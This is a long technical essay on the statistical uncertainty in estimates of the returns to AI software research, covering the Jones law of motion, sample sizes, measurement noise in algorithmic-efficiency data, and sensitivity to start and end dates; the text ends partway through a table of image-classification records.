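# Small samples and measurement noise in estimates of the returns to AI software research

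## The parameter r and the data behind it

The returns to research effort describe how much technical progress follows from an increase in research. In artificial intelligence, the term usually refers to software, meaning the training methods, model designs and code that determine how much a system can do with a given amount of computation. The parameter r measures these returns as the percentage gain in software efficiency that goes with a one percent rise in research effort. Doubling research effort eventually raises efficiency by about 41 percent if r is 0.5 and quadruples it if r is 2.

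The value of r matters because AI systems may come to do this research themselves. Better software would then provide more or better automated researchers, who would improve the software further, and r helps determine whether this loop speeds up or dies out. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) takes r to be about 1, the dividing line between these outcomes in the simplest model. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) reports central values from about 0.8 to about 3.5 for different kinds of software. Some of that spread may be real, since chess programs and image classifiers need not improve in the same way. But the data are thin. Several estimates cover a decade or less, and all of them rely on indirect estimates of efficiency gains and crude proxies for research effort.

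### Efficiency, effort and the Jones law

Algorithmic efficiency, written A, is the inverse of the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance. A doubles when the same performance takes half the computation. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, the training needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

Growth rates here are yearly changes in the natural logarithm, because logarithms turn repeated multiplication into addition. A factor of 700 over seven years is a growth rate of ln 700 / 7 ≈ 0.94 a year, or a factor of about 2.5 each year. Doubling every year is a growth rate of ln 2 ≈ 0.69, and tripling every year is ln 3 ≈ 1.10. The symbol g_A stands for the growth rate of efficiency, and g_I for the growth rate of research input, I, which is the effort that produces the efficiency gains. Researchers can't measure I directly,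 so they count authors, staff or experiments, or adjust spending for rising prices.

The economist Charles Jones proposed the usual link between the two quantities in 1995, for the productivity of whole economies. Others have since applied it to computer chips, crops and medicine. The Jones law of motion is

(dA/dt)/A = θ A^(−β) I^λ

The left side is the growth rate of efficiency. On the right, λ (lambda) measures how that growth responds to effort at a given moment. With λ = 0.5, four times as many researchers produce only twice the growth, perhaps because some duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find. With β = 0.5, the same effort yields half the percentage growth once efficiency has quadrupled. The constant θ (theta) sets the overall pace.

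When β is positive and a field's research workforce stays constant, efficiency grows as a power of time (t² for β = 0.5), so its percentage growth falls each year. Research effort has to grow to keep that percentage constant, and r = λ/β is then the ratio of efficiency's growth rate to effort's growth rate.

That claim takes three lines to derive. Call a path steady if A and I each grow at a constant rate. Then:

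g_A = θ A^(−β) I^λ (the Jones law)

ln g_A = ln θ − β ln A + λ ln I (taking logarithms)

0 = −β g_A + λ g_I, so r = λ/β = g_A/g_I (differentiating with respect to time, with g_A constant)

If efficiency triples each year while research input doubles, then r = ln 3 / ln 2 ≈ 1.58. The unknown θ cancels out, and we don't need to know λ and β separately.

The result holds only on the steady path, which a field may take a long time to reach. If g_A is not constant, the zero in the last line becomes the rate of change of ln g_A. Efficiency growth then drifts towards r × g_I, and the half-life of the gap is roughly the doubling time of research input divided by λ. With input doubling every year and λ = 0.5, the half-life is two years, which is short enough for a ten-year series. With input growing at 5 percent a year and λ = 1, it is about 14 years, and a decade of data would mostly record the approach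 to the path. Erdil and colleagues solve the law explicitly and reach a compatible conclusion, that the ratio of growth rates approximates r well when inputs rise throughout and λ is large, but can be misleading when λ is small.

### Why r = 1 is the threshold, and what moves it

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a companion piece to the paper by Erdil and colleagues from the research organisation where they worked, sets out the simplest case. AI systems do all the research, the stock of computing hardware c stays constant, and A measures how much research a given amount of computation can deliver. Research input is then I = cA, and the Jones law becomes

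(dA/dt)/A = θ c^λ A^(λ−β)

Whether growth speeds up or slows down depends on the sign of λ − β. If λ exceeds β, so that r > 1, the growth rate rises as efficiency rises. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5 (r = 1.2), each doubling of efficiency takes about 7 percent less time than the one before. If the first takes a year, all the doublings together take about 15 years, and within the model efficiency becomes infinite at that date. No real system reaches infinite efficiency, but growth would speed up for as long as the law holds. With λ = 0.4 and β = 0.5 (r = 0.8), each doubling takes about 7 percent longer than the last, so the growth rate falls. At exactly r = 1, growth is exponential.

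The threshold for r stays at 1 only if a one percent gain in efficiency adds one percent to research effort. Epoch AI points out that progress also needs experiments, and software gains may not reduce the computation those experiments require. Cunningham and colleagues generalise the condition by multiplying r by the percentage rise in research effort that a one percent rise in efficiency produces. In their model, growth accelerates on its own if the product exceeds 1. If scarce experimental compute holds that percentage down to 0.5, r has to exceed 2.

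The threshold can also fall below 1. Erdil and colleagues model an economy that invests output in capital and uses capital as the research input. In that model, r need only exceed 1 − α, where α is the exponent on capital in production. With the conventional α of one third, the threshold is about 0.67. How precisely r must be estimated therefore depends on the model, since an interval that lies well above 1 may still contain the threshold of a slightly different model.

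In the model, A is the efficiency of running AI researchers, but most machine-learning data measure the efficiency of training. As Epoch AI notes, an r above 1 for training efficiency does not mean quite what it would in the simple model.

### Two ways of estimating r

A quick way to estimate r is to divide the average growth rate of efficiency (A) by the average growth rate of research input (I) over the same period, so that r = g_A/g_I. This requires only the values of A and I at the start and end of the period. Cunningham and colleagues use this method for language models, with efficiency and effort both tripling each year, which gives r ≈ ln 3 / ln 3 = 1. The method assumes the steady path, and the start and end values can't be used to check that assumption because an exponential curve can be fitted to any two points.

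Regression uses the path in between. A regression finds the line, or with several explanatory variables the plane, that passes closest to a set of data points. Here the second line of the derivation supplies the equation. Cut the history into short intervals, compute the growth of A in each, and fit

ln(growth of A) = ln θ − β ln A + λ ln I + error

The slope on ln I estimates λ, the slope on ln A estimates −β, and r is λ divided by β. Both slopes are elasticities, the percentage change in one quantity that goes with a one percent change in another. Regression, unlike division, can in principle handle a field that has not settled onto its steady path, because it uses the years when growth was above or below trend.

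It also has stricter data requirements. Efficiency has to rise in every interval, because zero and negative growth have no logarithm. Erdil and colleagues could not apply the method to US productivity, which fell between 1976 and 1983. The intervals also have to be short enough for research input to stay nearly constant within each, but over a short interval a small error in A causes a large error in its measured growth. If A and I both grow at constant rates, the regression can recover only the ratio of those rates.

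Where Erdil and colleagues had enough data, they preferred a refined method, which adds random shocks to the Jones law and fits the parameter values that make the observed history most probable. The choice of method can change the estimate of r considerably. For the chess engine Stockfish, division gives 2.4 and the refined method gives 0.83.

The law has three unknowns, θ, β and λ. Each interval with a known growth of A and known input supplies one equation, so, as Erdil and colleagues note, three growth observations identify the law if it holds without noise. Three growth observations require four dated measurements of A. Real series contain noise, and its size is a fourth unknown, which raises the minimum to four growth observations (five measurements of A). These are the minimums for getting any estimate at all. With three observations, the fitted plane passes through every point whatever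 the data, so the fit doesn't show how wrong it might be. A fourth leaves one observation from which to judge the noise.

### Standard error, bias and interval

An estimate of r comes from only one history. If the same decade of research were rerun many times with the same true r but different accidents, such as a breakthrough arriving two years later, each run would produce a somewhat different estimate. The standard error is the typical distance of those estimates from their average, and bias is the distance between that average and the true r.

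If the observations are independent, the standard error shrinks with the square root of their number, so halving it takes four times as many observations. More data may not reduce bias at all. If the recorded measure of research effort always grows half as fast as true effort, dividing by its growth rate gives an r twice the true value, whether the data cover ten years or a hundred.

An interval turns the standard error into a range. Suppose efficiency has tripled each year on average, a growth rate of 1.10, and individual years scatter around that average with a standard deviation of 0.5. With ten independent years the standard error of the average is 0.5/√10 ≈ 0.16. A rough 95 percent interval extends two standard errors to each side, from 0.78 to 1.42, which means anything from a factor of 2.2 to a factor of 4.1 a year. If research input doubles each year, and if that figure is exactly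 right, the corresponding range for r is about 1.1 to 2.0 around the central 1.58. (A careful statistician would make it slightly wider still, because ten years is also a small sample from which to learn the scatter.)

A confidence interval comes from a procedure that captures the true value at a stated rate, such as in 95% of repetitions. A credible interval contains a stated share of the probability after the data have updated a prior, which describes how plausible each value was before the data arrived. Both depend on the statistical model. If the model is wrong or the measurements are biased, the true value can lie outside the interval far more often than the stated rate implies.

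### The available series

For machine learning, researchers measure efficiency in one of two ways. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) takes a level of performance that an early system reached and tracks how much computation later systems need to match it. Other researchers collect published results, fit a formula in which performance depends on computation, data and the calendar year, and use the coefficient on the year to measure algorithmic progress.

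Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, took the formula approach. They used data on 124 image classifiers tested on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, and found that the computation needed for a given accuracy halved every nine months. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, did the same for models that predict text. They gathered more than 400 models, of which about 231 had all the necessary information. Their main analysis kept at most three models per paper, which removed roughly 50 more. They found a halving time of about eight months.

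In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error. Dorner (2021), *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency*, counted the frames of play that successive programs needed to match the median score of DQN, an early program, across 57 Atari games. That number halved every 11 months. But a program can need fewer frames and still use more computation if it trains a larger network or passes over the same frames several times.

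Two series come from older branches of computer science. SAT solvers decide whether any assignment of true and false values can satisfy a logical formula. In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) ran three modern solvers on a computer from 1999 and three old solvers on a computer from 2019, using 200 benchmark problems with 15 minutes for each. The modern solvers on the old machine solved between 77 and 106 problems, and the old solvers on the modern machine solved between 71 and 93. Fichte and colleagues concluded that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware. Erdil and colleagues combined that conclusion with the customary two-year doubling of hardware performance to infer a two-year doubling time for SAT solvers. Their estimate therefore rests on a rough tie, and nobody measured the doubling time directly.

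For linear programming, the optimisation of a quantity under linear constraints, Erdil and colleagues use a comparison by Koch and others, who found a ninefold speed-up over about two decades, or a doubling every 6.3 years. Results in this field depend heavily on the benchmark. For the harder mixed-integer problems, in which some quantities must be whole numbers, Koch and others found a 50-fold speed-up, or a doubling about every three and a half years. Hernandez and Brown report a doubling every 13 months for mixed-integer problems over 21 years of commercial software releases. The periods and test problems differ, but with the same growth in research input, a doubling every 13 months would make r about three times as large as a doubling every three and a half years.

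The table lists these series alongside two that have many more observations. Erdil and colleagues assembled the data for every row except the one for language models, which uses the input measures that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

| Domain | Span | Usable growth observations | Output measure | Input measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 1 average rate | Computation needed for a given accuracy on ImageNet | Authors of papers on both computer vision and deep learning |
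| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 1 average rate | Frames of play needed to match an early program on Atari games | Authors of papers on reinforcement learning |
| Language models | 2012–2023 | 1 average rate | Computation needed for a given accuracy in predicting text | Staff of AI companies; stock of AI chips |
| SAT solvers | 1997–2018 | 1 average rate, inferred | Problems solved by old and new programs on old and new machines | Authors of papers on satisfiability |
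| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 1 average rate | Speed-up of solvers | Authors of papers on linear programming |
| Stockfish (chess) | 2013–2024 | 255 | Gains in playing strength, converted into equivalent computation | Test games run per day |
| US productivity | 1948–2014 | 66 | Output per combined unit of labour and capital | Spending on intellectual property divided by graduate wages |

For Stockfish, "test games run per day" refers to the number of completed tests of proposed changes on the project's public testing platform. Playing strength is converted using the project's own rule that a gain of 100 points on the Elo rating scale equals roughly a doubling of computation. For US productivity, 67 yearly levels give 66 yearly changes.

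Five of the seven rows contain a single average growth rate. Ho and colleagues, for example, use data on 231 language models, which helps pin down the rate of progress. But their formula assumes one constant exponential trend for the entire period, so the models together yield only one value of g_A. Splitting the sample by year would leave about 20 models for each year, spread over three text collections and a huge range of model sizes. Each of the five fields therefore supplies one growth observation for estimating r, while the Jones law needs three even without noise. A researcher can still estimate r by division, but cannot run a regression or check whether the field was on its steady path.

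Cunningham and colleagues defend the steady path for language models by citing the smooth historical rate of algorithmic progress, but a trend estimated by assuming a constant rate is weak evidence that progress was smooth. Ho and colleagues did test alternatives in which progress changes how performance scales with model size and data. Some of these predicted held-out results about as well as their preferred version, so the data are not enough to choose between them. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that a few changes to model architecture and training recipe account for most of the measured gain, with long stretches of minor refinement between them.

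The numerator and denominator of the language-model estimate also cover different years. The numerator is an average over 2012 to 2023, while the denominator is based on staff counts from 2022 to 2025, when hiring at the leading companies was exceptional. If research effort grew more slowly in the 2010s, the growth of I over the period that produced the efficiency gains was below ln 3, and using matching years would give an r above 1.

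## How uncertain the measured efficiency gains are

Measuring a gain in algorithmic efficiency requires knowing how much computation a training run used, how well the model performed, and how much computation older methods would have needed to match that performance. Developers can record the first two, but for large models hardly anyone pays for a second run with older methods, so researchers infer the gain from existing models. Recent estimates of the yearly gain range from about twofold to more than fiftyfold. Because g_A is the numerator of r, any percentage error in g_A produces the same percentage error in r.

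### Holding performance fixed

To track how much computation it takes to reach a fixed benchmark score, a researcher records the date and training computation of each new model that reaches the score, and keeps only the models that used less computation than every earlier one. The researcher then plots the logarithm of computation against date and fits a line to the points. The line's downward slope is g_A.

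Hernandez and Brown re-implemented 15 open-source image classifiers and found a 44-fold fall in the computation needed to match AlexNet, the leading system of 2012, or a doubling of efficiency every 16 months. Epoch AI objects in *Revisiting algorithmic progress* that the result depends on the target score they chose. If the score is easy, early methods soon reach it with more computation alone, and better algorithms seem to add little. If it is hard, early methods might need an enormous amount of computation to reach it, and nearly all the improvement is attributed to algorithms.

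Estimates for language models are similarly sensitive. As a check on their main analysis, Ho and colleagues tracked the computation needed to match three models at predicting text. It halved every 5.9 months for GPT-2, every 6.9 months for Gopher and every 14.9 months for Megatron-LM. These rates correspond to yearly efficiency gains of 4.1, 3.3 and 1.7 times, even though the task was the same.

Lines like these are often fitted to only a handful of points. The standard error of a fitted slope is σ / √Σ(t − t̄)², where σ is the typical error in each logarithm, t is the date of a model and t̄ is the average date. If three models are released half a year apart and the computation recorded for each is typically wrong by a factor of two, then σ = ln 2 ≈ 0.69 and the standard error is 0.69/√0.5 ≈ 0.98. If efficiency really tripled each year (g_A ≈ 1.10), estimates within two standard errors of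 the true value would range from an apparent fall in efficiency to a 21-fold yearly gain.

The selection rule adds a bias on top of this noise. A model is included only if its recorded computation is lower than that of every earlier model, so the line always slopes downwards. Even in a field with no progress, random errors in the records would produce some apparent gain.

### Fitting a scaling law with a time trend

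The formula approach can use models of every performance level, and not only those that happen to match a chosen score. It adds a time trend to a scaling law, which relates a model's performance to its size and its training data. Apart from constants that differ between text collections, the formula in the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues has the form

L = a N^(−p) e^(−ut) + b D^(−q) e^(−vt)

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next word. N is the number of adjustable parameters in the model, D is the amount of training text and t is time in years. The exponents p and q describe the benefit of a larger model and of more text, while u and v describe improvement over time.

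To read efficiency off the fit, rewrite N^(−p) e^(−ut) as (N e^((u/p)t))^(−p). One year of progress then does as much for the loss as multiplying the model's size by e^(u/p). By the same step it does as much as multiplying the training text by e^(v/q). Training computation is roughly proportional to N times D, so the two rates add up:

g_A = u/p + v/q

The published values are u = 0.004, p = 0.068, v = 0.036 and q = 0.040. They give g_A ≈ 0.06 + 0.90 = 0.96, so the required computation halves every 8.7 months.

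Each term in that sum is poorly determined. The 95 percent intervals for u and v both include zero, so neither kind of progress, taken individually, is statistically distinguishable from zero. But when the estimate of progress in the use of data is lower, the estimate for the use of parameters is higher, so their combined effect varies less than either part. Dividing by small exponents also magnifies errors. The interval for q runs from 0.023 to 0.062, so with v held at 0.036, the data term alone ranges from 0.58 to 1.57.

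Ho and colleagues obtained their interval by bootstrapping. They drew a new sample of models at random from the original one, allowing repeats, and fitted the formula again, repeating this 100 times. The spread of the results approximates the spread that would come from collecting fresh data. The median halving time was 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. The limits of this interval are rough because, with only 100 repetitions, each is set by the two or three most extreme fits at its end.

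Ho and colleagues also had to choose a formula. They compared 15 versions, each with six settings of a penalty that discourages extreme coefficients, for a total of 90 specifications. They scored each specification by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its loss from the others. The version they preferred had an average squared error of 0.0486, and the best had 0.0485. This difference is too small to justify discarding the alternatives, so they also pooled the results of the ten best. The table shows the pooled result and other variations.

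| Variation in the 2024 analysis | Median halving time, months | 95% interval, months |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred formula | 8.4 | 4.5 to 14.3 |
| Ten best-predicting specifications pooled | 7.8 | 1.5 to 17.6 |
| Minimum loss that no model can go below | 8.8 | 4.2 to 18.7 |
| Adjustment for vocabulary size | 8.0 | 4.0 to 17.1 |
| Repeated passes over the text counted as data, models with unknown passes dropped | 3.5 | 1.4 to 20.9 |
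| Repeated passes counted as data, unknown cases set to one pass | 9.1 | 4.8 to 16.9 |
| Only models that predate or avoid the transformer design | 8.8 | −30.6 to 34.8 |

Most of the medians lie between eight and nine months. This gives some reassurance about the formula but much less about the rate, because all the rows draw on the same collection of models. In the two rows on repeated passes, dropping the roughly 90 models with an unknown number of passes cuts the median to 3.5 months, an 11-fold yearly gain, and including them with a guessed value brings it back to about nine months. Both rows define training data in the same way, so most of that difference comes from which models are in the sample.

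The last row excludes the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and so drops about half the data. A negative halving time means that estimated efficiency falls over time. With this smaller sample, Ho and colleagues could no longer distinguish progress from no progress.

### From months to a standard error

Halving times are awkward for calculating r, which needs the growth rate g_A. If T is the halving time in months, then

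g_A = ln 2 / (T/12) ≈ 8.32/T

The preferred result of the 2024 study converts as follows:

- T = 14.3 months gives g_A ≈ 0.58, a factor of 1.8 a year.
- T = 8.4 months gives g_A ≈ 0.99, a factor of 2.7 a year.
- T = 4.5 months gives g_A ≈ 1.85, a factor of 6.3 a year.

For a normal distribution, a 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the centre. The standard error of g_A is therefore about (1.85 − 0.58) / (2 × 1.96) ≈ 0.32, or a third of the central value.

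This is an approximation, because the interval for g_A is lopsided, extending 0.41 below the centre and 0.86 above it. The interval is closer to symmetric for the logarithm of g_A, which has a standard error of ln(14.3/4.5) / 3.92 ≈ 0.29, or a proportional error of roughly 30 percent in g_A.

The same conversion gives a standard error of 0.63 for the ten pooled specifications, about twice that of the preferred one. Because variance is the square of the standard error, the choice of specification would account for nearly four fifths of the pooled variance if all ten had the same sampling error as the preferred one. The true share is probably lower, since some of the other specifications have larger sampling errors. Still, an interval from a single specification omits a large part of the uncertainty.

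### Estimates since the 2024 study

For a while the central estimates seemed to agree. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three sources with halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months. The first is the 2024 study, and the second is a guess by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic. The interval in the 2024 study implies an error of several months. If all three figures had errors that large, such close agreement would be surprising, so it is poor evidence that any of them is precise. Later estimates are higher and much further apart.

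One reason for new methods is that current models soon reach nearly full marks on most benchmarks, which then no longer separate good models from better ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They assumed that a score follows an S-shaped curve in the difference between a model's capability and a benchmark's difficulty, which let them place every model on one scale. GPT-4, from March 2023, has a capability of 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 has 2.65. They then related capability C to training computation F:

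C = k ln F + b

Here k is the benefit of more computation and b is the quality of the methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, reaching the same capability takes e^(Δb/k) times less computation, so g_A = Δb/k.

Estimating k requires groups of models that share a training recipe but differ in computation. Only three groups had enough data: Meta's LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1 families, with four models each. Their values of k were 0.18, 0.20 and 0.12 respectively, averaging 0.168. With Δb = 0.297, the central estimate is g_A ≈ 1.77, or about sixfold a year. Taken separately, the families give estimates of fivefold (95 percent interval 2 to 10), fourfold (1 to 10) and twentyfold (7 to 50), and the overall range of 1 to 50 spans all three intervals.

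A modest difference in k has such a large effect because k enters the calculation twice. A low k means that computation explains less of the observed improvement, which leaves more for better methods to explain. It also means that a given improvement in methods would have taken more computation to match. Rearranging the equation shows both effects at once:

g_A = (yearly rise in capability)/k − (growth rate of computation)

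Capability at the frontier rose by about 0.55 units a year, and the central estimate implies that computation grew at a rate of about 1.5. With k = 0.20, this formula gives a gain of 3.5 times a year, and with k = 0.12 it gives 22 times. Both results are close to the published values for those families.

Three slopes are a very small sample. If we treat them as random draws, their average has a standard error of about 0.024, and moving k by that amount in either direction gives gains of fourfold to tenfold a year. But with three observations, a 95 percent interval extends 4.3 standard errors to each side. That puts k between about 0.06 and 0.27, and the yearly gain between 1.7-fold and more than a thousandfold. Nobody proposes the upper figure, but it can't be ruled out from these three slopes alone.

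Ho, Denain and colleagues also estimated k from every model in the collection with known training computation. They then followed the models with the best methods at each date and got a gain of 3.5 times a year, with a narrow interval of 2.6 to 4.8. They warn that this approach is biased because newer models tend to have both more computation and better methods, so the slope includes some of the methods' effect. When they instead regressed capability on both computation and release date, they got a gain of 20 times a year, with an interval of 7 to 40. These nominal 95 percent intervals don't overlap, so if they concern the same rate, at least one misses it.

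Their fixed-performance check was even noisier. Across ten narrow bands of capability, the computation needed fell by a factor of 2 to 400 a year, with a median of about 10. To show how such figures arise, they compare GPT-5 with Grok 4. GPT-5 appeared about a month later, performed similarly and used roughly a fifth of the training computation. Treating that difference as one month of progress implies a yearly factor of 5¹², or about 240 million.

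*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives a much higher estimate. It estimates catch-up progress, which is how quickly the computation needed to match an existing level of capability falls. It applies the fixed-performance method to models from 2023 to 2025 and fits a separate line for each capability level. The median slope is a 16-fold gain per year, and a subjectively weighted mean is about 60-fold.

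The figures 16 and 60 are two averages of the same slopes, so the range between them is not a confidence interval. As growth rates they are 2.8 and 4.1, so the choice of average alone changes g_A by four times the standard error in the 2024 study. A commenter on the full version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* noted that three of the middle levels imply gains of 16 to 26 times, and considered even these an overestimate of catch-up progress. The forecast accompanying the MIRI estimate is lower than the 60× in the title, at about 20-fold for the following year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200.

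In February 2026 Anson Ho, joint first author of the 2024 study, reviewed this literature for Epoch AI's newsletter. He found intervals for the efficiency gain that together ranged from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. His best guess was about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50. That estimate covers all training computation, including the further training that turns a text predictor into a reasoning model or assistant. He said the figure might change from day to day.

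The table gives these results as growth rates. An 80 percent interval extends 1.28 standard errors to each side, so the standard error is the interval's width divided by 2.56, rather than by the 3.92 used for a 95 percent interval.

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly gain | Interval or range | g_A | Approximate standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Text prediction, 2012–2023 | 2.7× | 1.8–6.3× (95%) | 0.99 | 0.32 |
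| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Combined benchmarks | 6× | 1–50× (across families) | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| MIRI, historical | Catch-up progress, 2023–2025 | 16× or 60× | none | 2.8 or 4.1 | none |
| MIRI, forecast | Catch-up progress, following year | 20× | 2–200× (80%) | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Epoch AI, February 2026 | All training computation | 10× | 2–50× (80%) | 2.3 | 1.3 |

The 1.0 for the combined benchmarks comes from treating the range across families as a 95 percent interval, which it only loosely resembles. The entries of 1.8 and 1.3 summarise personal judgements that already allow for flawed methods. Only the 0.32 is strictly sampling error, and it is the smallest number in the column.

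### Sampling error and differences of definition

Collecting the same kind of data on ten times as many independent models would reduce that 0.32 to about 0.10. It would not narrow the gap between the growth rates in the first and last rows, 0.99 and 2.3, because the two estimates cover different things. They also cover different years, so part of the gap may be a real change in the rate of progress.

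Estimates differ partly in which computation they include. DistilBERT, a compact language model, kept 97 percent of the capability of a larger model, BERT, and took 3 percent of the computation to train. It was trained through distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one. Efficiency rose 33-fold if only the final training run is counted, but total computation rose by 3 percent if the count includes training BERT, which DistilBERT needed to imitate. Ho, Denain and colleagues removed distilled models from their main analysis for this reason, but developers often don't disclose whether they used distillation.

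The estimate also depends on which models are followed. The sixfold estimate from the combined benchmarks traces the most capable models over time. When Ho, Denain and colleagues traced the models with the best methods, whatever their size, the central estimate rose to ninefold, with a range from 3 to 40. The first approach suits questions about the leading developers, and the second suits questions about how soon others can match them.

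The measured gain also depends on the size of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports experiments on the combined effect of many innovations. At the performance of a transformer trained with 10¹⁵ operations, the total gain over the LSTM, an older design, was 7.9-fold, and at 10¹⁶ operations it could be about 20-fold. Extending the trend in the 2024 study from 2014 to 2023 gives a gain of 22,000-fold, though Ho and colleagues acknowledge that they observed nothing that large in their data. For the largest runs, the experiments imply a similar total of more than 20,000-fold, or about 2.2-fold a year, but Ho objects that this extrapolates from small models across five orders of magnitude. If gains depend on scale, no single value of A describes the field in a given year, however large the sample.

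Definitions also differ on whether better training data counts as an algorithmic improvement. The formula in the 2024 study can't separate the two, because cleaner text and a method that learns more from each sentence both reduce the amount of text a model needs. Ho now suspects that much of the measured progress comes from data. In his example, DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years after GPT-2, so a tenfold yearly gain would make it a million times more efficient. The changes in design between the two models can't easily explain a gain that large. If an estimate of r uses an efficiency figure that includes better data, its measure of research effort should include the people and money spent on producing that data.

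### Where the errors come from

Training computation is the least reliable input. Leading developers often don't publish it, so outsiders have to estimate it. This has become a bigger problem since late 2024. Ho, Denain and colleagues report that every model that advanced the capability frontier between October 2024 and their study was a reasoning model, which receives substantial further training after the initial run. They found too little public information to establish how fast the computation used in this later stage is growing. Random errors in the figures for individual models widen the interval around the estimate, but an omission that grows over time biases the trend. If the recorded figure goes from complete to half the true total over two years, the measured g_A is too high by ln 2 / 2 ≈ 0.35, which is more than the standard error in the 2024 study.

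AI developers know their own figures for growth in algorithmic efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues list this growth among the biggest unknowns that company data could help settle.

Benchmark scores also contain errors. Studies of language models often report perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next word. A year of algorithmic progress lowers perplexity by around 10 percent, and Ho and colleagues found that ordinary differences in testing can change it by as much. In one case, changing how the test text was prepared moved perplexity by about 10 percent, and changing how far the test window advances at each step can have a similar effect. Including Wikipedia and other high-quality text in the training data lowered one model's perplexity on a Wikipedia test from 8.27 to 5.59.

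Such differences largely average out over hundreds of models if they are unrelated to the date, but they create a bias if testing has become steadily more favourable. Ho and colleagues consider the yearly changes in procedure too small to explain a 10 percent yearly fall, which is reasonable for most of the changes. A possible exception is the length of text a model can take into account. They roughly calculate that longer contexts may have reduced the loss each year by 10 to 60 percent of the amount that algorithmic progress did. Whether to subtract that reduction is again partly a matter of definition, since better algorithms also made it possible to handle longer text.

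Scores on newer benchmarks can rise because developers train for the tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues compared benchmarks that leading companies report with others that they don't. Estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the reported ones, but random splits of the benchmarks produced differences of that size often enough that the gap could be due to chance.

Few models lie near the frontier, and those that do have tended to combine new methods with more computation. If every model's computation lay exactly on one exponential trend over time, no regression could separate the effect of computation from that of time. When the correlation is imperfect, it multiplies the variance of each estimated effect by 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between release date and the logarithm of computation. At ρ = 0.9 the multiplier is 5.3, so 200 models would estimate the time trend about as precisely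 as 38 models whose release dates and computation were uncorrelated.

The number of models also overstates the amount of independent evidence. A single paper on the OPT family contributed 14 models to the original collection of Ho and colleagues, all from one team using similar methods. They estimated a correlation of about 0.45 between the errors of models in the same paper. For m models with correlation ρ, the effective sample size is

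m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The 14 OPT models therefore provide about as much information as two independent models, and three models from one paper provide as much as 1.6. When Ho and colleagues allowed for this correlation explicitly, instead of limiting each paper to three models, the median halving time was 8.1 months and the interval ran from 2.9 to 13.8 months. On the logarithmic scale, that interval is about a third wider than the one from the preferred analysis.

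This correction works paper by paper, but some laboratories have better code, data and staff than others and keep those advantages from one paper to the next. The 2024 formula assumes that every laboratory has equally good methods at any given date. If the better laboratories also train the larger models, the fit attributes part of their advantage to computation and understates g_A. If they entered the sample later than the weaker ones, the fit attributes their advantage to the passing of time and overstates g_A. Ho reports an argument by the researcher Parker Whitfill that the true growth rate could be as low as one-ninth of the 2024 study's estimate. The rate would then be 0.11 rather than 0.99, a gain of about 12 percent a year, which is far below the lower end of the published interval. Adding more models from the same laboratories would narrow that interval without correcting the bias.

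## How start and end dates change the measured rate

An average growth rate also depends on the years it covers. With a decade of data or less, moving the start or end date by a year or two can change the rate as much as many of the errors in the records do.

### Errors at the ends of a series

The simplest growth rate uses two dated measurements:

g_A = (ln A_end − ln A_start) / T

If the first and last models are T years apart, an error of e in the logarithm of either model's computation makes the measured rate wrong by e/T. Suppose the recorded computation for the last model is a third of the true value, so that e = ln 3 ≈ 1.10. The measured rate is then too high by 0.27 a year over a four-year window, but by only 0.11 over ten years. If efficiency really doubles every year (g_A ≈ 0.69), these errors raise the estimate of r by 40 percent and 16 percent.

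A fitted line uses the observations in between as well, but it doesn't weight them equally. An error e in the observation at date t changes the slope by

e × (t − t̄) / Σ(t − t̄)²

where t̄ is the average date. An observation at the average date has no effect on the slope, and the observations furthest from it have the most. Statisticians call this kind of influence leverage.

With 11 yearly observations over ten years, a threefold error in the last one changes the fitted slope by 0.05, less than half as much as it changes a slope calculated from the two endpoints alone. With five yearly observations over four years, the same error changes the fitted slope by 0.22, so fitting a line gives little protection against it. With three evenly spaced observations, fitting a line gives no protection, because the slope depends only on the two endpoints.

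Errors in the dates matter too, especially over short periods. The developers of OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota 2, later retrained it to the same skill with a fifth of the computation. Hernandez and Brown's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* puts the interval at two months, and OpenAI's *AI and Efficiency*, the company's announcement of that research, puts it at three. A fivefold gain in two months implies a yearly gain of 5⁶, or 15,625-fold, while the same gain in three months implies 5⁴, or 625-fold. Hernandez and Brown warn against comparing such a short burst by one team with the trend for a whole field.

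### The image-classification records

Hernandez and Brown's main result is a 44-fold gain over seven years in the efficiency of training a model to AlexNet's accuracy. OpenAI's *Algorithmic Efficiency SOTA Submissions*, a public list that accompanied the research, gives a date for each of the six models that held the record.

| Model | Date | Gain over AlexNet |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | June 2012 | 1× |
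| GoogLeNet | September 2014 | 4.3× |
| MobileNet | April 2017 | 11× |
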